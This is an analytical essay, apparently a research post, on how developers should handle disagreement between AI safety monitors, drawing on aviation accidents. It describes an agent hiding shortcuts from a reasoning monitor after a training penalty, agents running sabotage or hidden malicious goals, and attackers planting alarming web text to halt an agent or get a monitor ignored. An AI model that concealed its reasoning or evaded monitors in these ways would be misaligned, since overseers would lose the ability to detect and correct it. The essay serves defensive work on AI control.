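| No monitor checks it | 1% | 99 needless restrictions |
| Both monitors clear it | 0.003% | about 36,000 needless restrictions |

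The threshold for restricting a disputed action is the same as for an action that nobody has checked. If the possible harm outweighs the drawbacks of restricting disputed actions, the developer should therefore restrict unchecked actions too. Under such a policy, an action goes ahead only when both monitors clear it. That may be sensible for an agent that controls a power station, but the severity of the possible harm justifies it, and the monitors' disagreement adds no further reason.

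### Unequal, faulty and unprepared monitors

A defender of the policy can reply that this example is unrealistic. The two reports cancel because the monitors in it are equally good, always work and are never used in situations that their error rates don't cover.

If a developer pairs one of the example's monitors with Anthropic's two-stage action classifier, the probability of harm is about 10% when only the classifier flags an action and 3% when only the other monitor does. Restricting the model is then justified if allowing a harmful action is worse than about 9 needless restrictions in the first case, or about 31 in the second. Disagreement between these monitors raises the probability of harm, but separate rules for the two cases would work better than one rule for all disagreements.

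A possible fault can raise or lower the threshold, depending on which monitor it affects. If there is a 5% chance that the monitor that cleared the action is stuck, the threshold falls from 99 to about 51, but if the monitor that flagged the action has that chance of being stuck instead, the threshold rises to about 190. A possible fault is therefore a reason to find out which monitor is faulty, but only sometimes a reason to restrict the agent.

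The reply is strongest in unfamiliar situations, where the measured error rates may be meaningless. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 actions are of a new kind, that a fifth of these are harmful, and that each monitor flags half of them at random. The monitors will disagree on about 50 of the new actions and about 940 ordinary ones. Only 2% of all disputed actions are harmful, so restricting them is worthwhile only if a missed harm is more than 50 times as bad as a needless restriction.

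If the monitors are wrong on only 0.1% of ordinary actions, they disagree on about 20 ordinary actions and 50 new ones. About 15% of the disputed actions are then harmful, and the threshold falls to about 6. Disagreement is a good warning of an unfamiliar situation if the monitors almost never disagree in familiar ones. Few AI monitors are this accurate today, although many aircraft sensors are.

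### Why the policy becomes "restrict on any alarm"

A policy of restricting an action when two yes-or-no monitors disagree about it must also cover actions that both monitors flag, since no developer would restrict an action that one monitor flags and allow an action that both flag. The policy is then the same as restricting any action that at least one monitor flags.

The same is true of any number of yes-or-no monitors, since either they all clear an action or at least one flags it. A developer can follow the policy without comparing the monitors. The developer still has to choose whether to restrict on any alarm or require two, but this is the ordinary tradeoff between missing harm and stopping safe actions.

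Disagreement can add information when monitors return graded scores, because these distinguish a near-tie such as 0.52 and 0.48 from a serious conflict such as 0.95 and 0.05. But the gap between scores is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a developer restricts any action whose two scores differ by more than 0.5. An action with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 goes ahead, while one with scores of 0.7 and 0.1 does not, even though the monitors together found less evidence against the second action. This rule makes sense only if such a large gap is unusual enough to suggest that a monitor is broken or that the agent has cleaned up the text one monitor reads.

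Conflict also adds information when there are more than two possible explanations. Suppose an agent deletes a log file. One monitor concludes that the agent is committing sabotage, and another that an outsider has taken over its account. Both raise an alarm, so a record of yes-or-no verdicts shows agreement. But removing the agent's permissions may not keep out an intruder who has the account's password, so the developer needs to know that the monitors disagree about the cause.

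### Too many alarms, and alarms on demand

Restricting a model whenever its monitors disagree produces many alarms. If a person reviews only the actions that both monitors flag, the queue holds 115 actions, of which about 90 are harmful. Adding the disputed actions raises it to 1,065, of which about 100 are harmful. When nine in ten alarms are false, reviewers may stop looking closely, which is called alarm fatigue. If a reviewer recognises 99% of the harmful actions in the short queue, the extra alarms make the system less safe once that rate falls below about 90% in the long queue.

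A single bad monitor can also stop the agent. If a faulty update raised one monitor's false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%, the monitors would disagree on about 3,170 safe actions instead of about 940, without catching any more harm.

If disagreement alone can restrict a model, an attacker could cause it deliberately. To halt a company's purchasing agent, an attacker might put alarming text on a web page that the agent has to read, so that a judge flags whatever the agent does next. Unsafe models can force consensus sampling to abstain in a similar way. If the developer responds by ignoring a monitor that raises too many alarms, an attacker could trigger false alarms until the monitor is ignored, then carry out the real attack. Checking the agent's action with a monitor that does not read the web page is safer than stopping the agent or ignoring the alarm.

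### How training can weaken the signal

If monitors can restrict a model during training, they also affect what it learns, even if nobody intends a penalty. Blocking an action often makes the model fail its task and earn less reward. The model can avoid being blocked by behaving better or by leaving less evidence for a monitor to find.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

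The effect on disagreement depends on which monitors the training reaches. Suppose one monitor reads actions and flags 95% of shortcuts, whether or not the model mentions them. Another reads the reasoning and flags 95% of the shortcuts that the model mentions but only 5% of the others. With Google's two percentages, 100 shortcuts would produce these reports:

| Reports | 11.2% unmentioned | 36.4% unmentioned |
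|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 80.7 | 59.1 |
| They disagree | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Neither flags | 0.8 | 1.9 |

Here the penalty doubles the number of disagreements. Blocking only when both monitors raise an alarm would stop far fewer shortcuts, but restricting the model when either one does would still stop 98 of the 100. The disagreement disappears when training also rewards the model for making its actions look harmless, because both monitors then clear them. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one monitor's verdicts from influencing training at all, including through the effect of blocked tasks on reward.

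### Air France 447

Aircraft designers have long had to decide what an automatic system should do when its sensors disagree. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes one such case in detail, involving an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft measured its airspeed in three places, and its flight control computers normally used the middle value. If one value strayed too far from the other two, the computers rejected it and averaged the rest. If the remaining two then differed too much, the computers rejected both and switched to a mode with fewer protections. The autopilot needed at least two valid sources of air data.

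Ice crystals probably blocked the speed probes over the Atlantic. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The system worked in the sense that it detected the conflict and stopped steering by unreliable readings, but it handed control to two surprised copilots, at night and in turbulence, while the captain was resting. One of them pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. In less than a minute, it was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. It stalled and, about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, hit the sea with 228 people on board.

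The conflict was brief, with the speed wrong for 29 seconds on the left display and for at most 61 seconds on the right one. But the autopilot would not re-engage by itself, and by the time the readings recovered, the crew had a much worse problem. The computers had also removed the protection that normally prevents the pilots from stalling the aircraft, because it relied on the same air data, so the crew did not have it when they needed it.

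The crew had little help understanding why they had control. No message clearly indicated that the measured airspeeds were inconsistent. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. The copilots noticed that they had lost reliable speeds, but neither called for the procedure that covers this. Neither had trained in flight at high altitude to use that procedure or to fly the aircraft by hand. According to BEA, their initial surprise would have been normal for any crew.

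Alarms made matters worse. Another warning sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. They may have missed it among the other sounds, or may not have believed it. In earlier incidents with faulty airspeeds, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant.

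The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the aircraft was still deeply stalled, because the computers then treated the sensor readings it relied on as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by raising the nose again, which stopped the warning. An AI monitor that gives no alerts outside its working range could mislead a reviewer in the same way, unless the display distinguishes "no valid reading" from "no harm found".

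The accident shows that detecting a conflict correctly is not enough, because the pilots also had to understand what had happened and fly the aircraft by hand within seconds. But one accident is too little evidence to conclude that handing over control usually fails. In the earlier incidents known to the manufacturer and regulators, crews had stayed close to their flight paths, which is partly why the existing procedure seemed adequate.

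### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had the opposite problem, because its original design did not compare its sensors. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), a function called MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) becomes too high. This makes the control column feel as heavy as regulations require in some unusual manoeuvres.

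The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a false high reading could make MCAS push the nose down during a normal flight. If the pilots corrected this with the electric trim switch, MCAS could repeat the command five seconds after they released it. Erroneous data from a single sensor activated MCAS in two crashes, which killed 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. The cockpit had an alert for disagreement between the sensors, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

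The redesigned system compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it rejects the readings, disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew. Disagreement alone triggers this restriction, and the system doesn't try to work out which sensor is right. This is reasonable because working sensors of this type should give similar readings, so a large difference probably means a fault. A false activation can also be catastrophic, while the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

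Boeing and the FAA checked that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules both with and without MCAS. They also tested failures in simulators, and the FAA concluded that no MCAS failure required exceptional skill or an immediate reaction from the pilots, whereas the A330's crew had to take over flying at once.

The redesign also limits what MCAS can do even when the sensors agree. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can no longer control the aircraft with the column. These limits give some protection if both sensors are wrong in the same way. An AI developer could similarly limit how much money an agent can spend or how many files it can delete, whatever its monitors report.

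### What is safe halfway through a task?

An aircraft can still fly with MCAS switched off, but stopping an AI agent does not always leave a working system. An agent replacing the passwords that a company's servers use to reach a database would take the service down if it stopped after changing the database but before updating the servers. An agent that stopped while moving customer records could leave some in neither the old system nor the new one. In such cases, a monitor may flag each remaining step as risky even though completing the task is now the safest course.

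Interruptions would also be frequent. If monitors disagree on 9.5% of steps and the steps are independent, an agent has only a 0.7% chance of finishing a 50-step task without a disagreement. The chance rises to about 90% if each monitor is wrong on only 0.1% of steps. A developer who restricts on disagreement must therefore assume that, with today's monitors, the agent could stop at almost any point in a long task.

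Some tasks can be arranged so that an agent can safely stop partway through. Database engineers group related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Similarly, an agent moving records can copy them, check the copies and delete the originals only at the end. Monitors can then assess the whole plan before the first irreversible step and pause the agent where waiting does little damage. Other tasks, such as controlling a machine, cannot be arranged this way. The developer then needs a fallback that keeps the machine running, perhaps a simpler program with fixed limits.

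The developer should test the restricted state as thoroughly as the normal one, by interrupting the agent at many points in a trial environment and recording what breaks. The Air France 447 crash suggests testing the person who takes over as well. A reviewer who sees only "monitors disagree" learns very little, and needs to know which monitor flagged what, which steps the agent has completed, and how long the task can safely wait.

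### Choosing a response

A developer has many options between ignoring a disagreement and blocking the action. The table compares five of them for the 950 disputed actions in the running example. Each needless block counts as a loss of 1 unit, each review by a person as 0.3, and each check by a third monitor as 0.01. The comparison assumes that the person is always correct and that the third monitor is as accurate as the first two, with errors independent of theirs. The last two columns show the total loss if each missed harm counts as 100 units or 1,000.

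| Response to the 950 disputed actions | Missed harm costs 100 | Missed harm costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Log the disagreement and allow the action | 950 | 9,500 |
| Block every action | 941 | 941 |
| Hold every action for a person | 285 | 285 |
| Ask a third monitor and block what it flags | 104 | 532 |
| Ask a third monitor and hold what it flags for a person | 74 | 501 |

Blocking every disputed action is never the best choice in this example. The third monitor flags about 56 of the 950 disputed actions, including 9 of the 9.5 harmful ones, so restricting only the flagged actions avoids most of the needless restrictions. If each missed harm counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the 0.5 harmful actions that the third monitor misses on average add a loss of 500 units, and having a person review every disputed action is better. The third monitor would be less useful if it tended to miss the same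 harmful actions as either of the other two.

Logging disagreements is worthwhile whatever else the developer does, because it takes almost no resources and lets the developer count them over time. Logging alone suits actions that the developer can easily undo.

Monitors can also discuss a case together. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested this with three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models read records of 50 agent runs, half of which contained a hidden malicious goal, and rated how suspicious each run was on a scale from 0 to 10. They then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on a score.

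The agreed scores were more accurate than the average of the models' separate scores, with an improvement in 19 of the 25 runs that contained sabotage. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that this did not increase false alarms, but the harmless runs were too easy to test that properly. None had an average suspicion score above 2.7 even before discussion. A harder test would include harmless runs that look suspicious, since those cause most disagreements in practice. In two of the study's other tasks, estimating the number of disks in a jar and reviewing research papers, groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

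Deliberation also removes the disagreement that prompted it. When the models rated the runs again in private, they repeated the agreed score in 417 of 447 cases. A developer who uses this method should save the original scores first, so that the only warning isn't lost if a mistaken monitor persuades the others.

Holding an action for human review works if the task can wait and the reviewer has evidence that the monitors lacked. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may repeat a judge's mistake. The developer also has to decide what happens if nobody responds, because a hold with no time limit effectively blocks the action.

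Cutting an agent's permissions also affects its later actions, so it is a better response to a pattern of disagreements than to a single one. In the running example, an agent that takes 200 actions should cause about 19 disagreements, and fewer than one such agent in a thousand would cause 35 or more by chance. If one agent causes that many while others doing similar work do not, the developer has reason to remove its access to sensitive systems during an investigation. If disagreements rise for every agent at once, a faulty monitor is a more likely cause, and cutting permissions would then restrict all the agents because of the monitor's errors.

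Blocking is appropriate when an action is irreversible, nobody can review it in time, and the loss from harm is above the threshold. If only the first two options in the table are available and a missed harm counts as a loss of 1,000 units, blocking the disputed actions leads to about a tenth of the loss from allowing them. In that case, the developer should also block similar actions that no monitor has checked.
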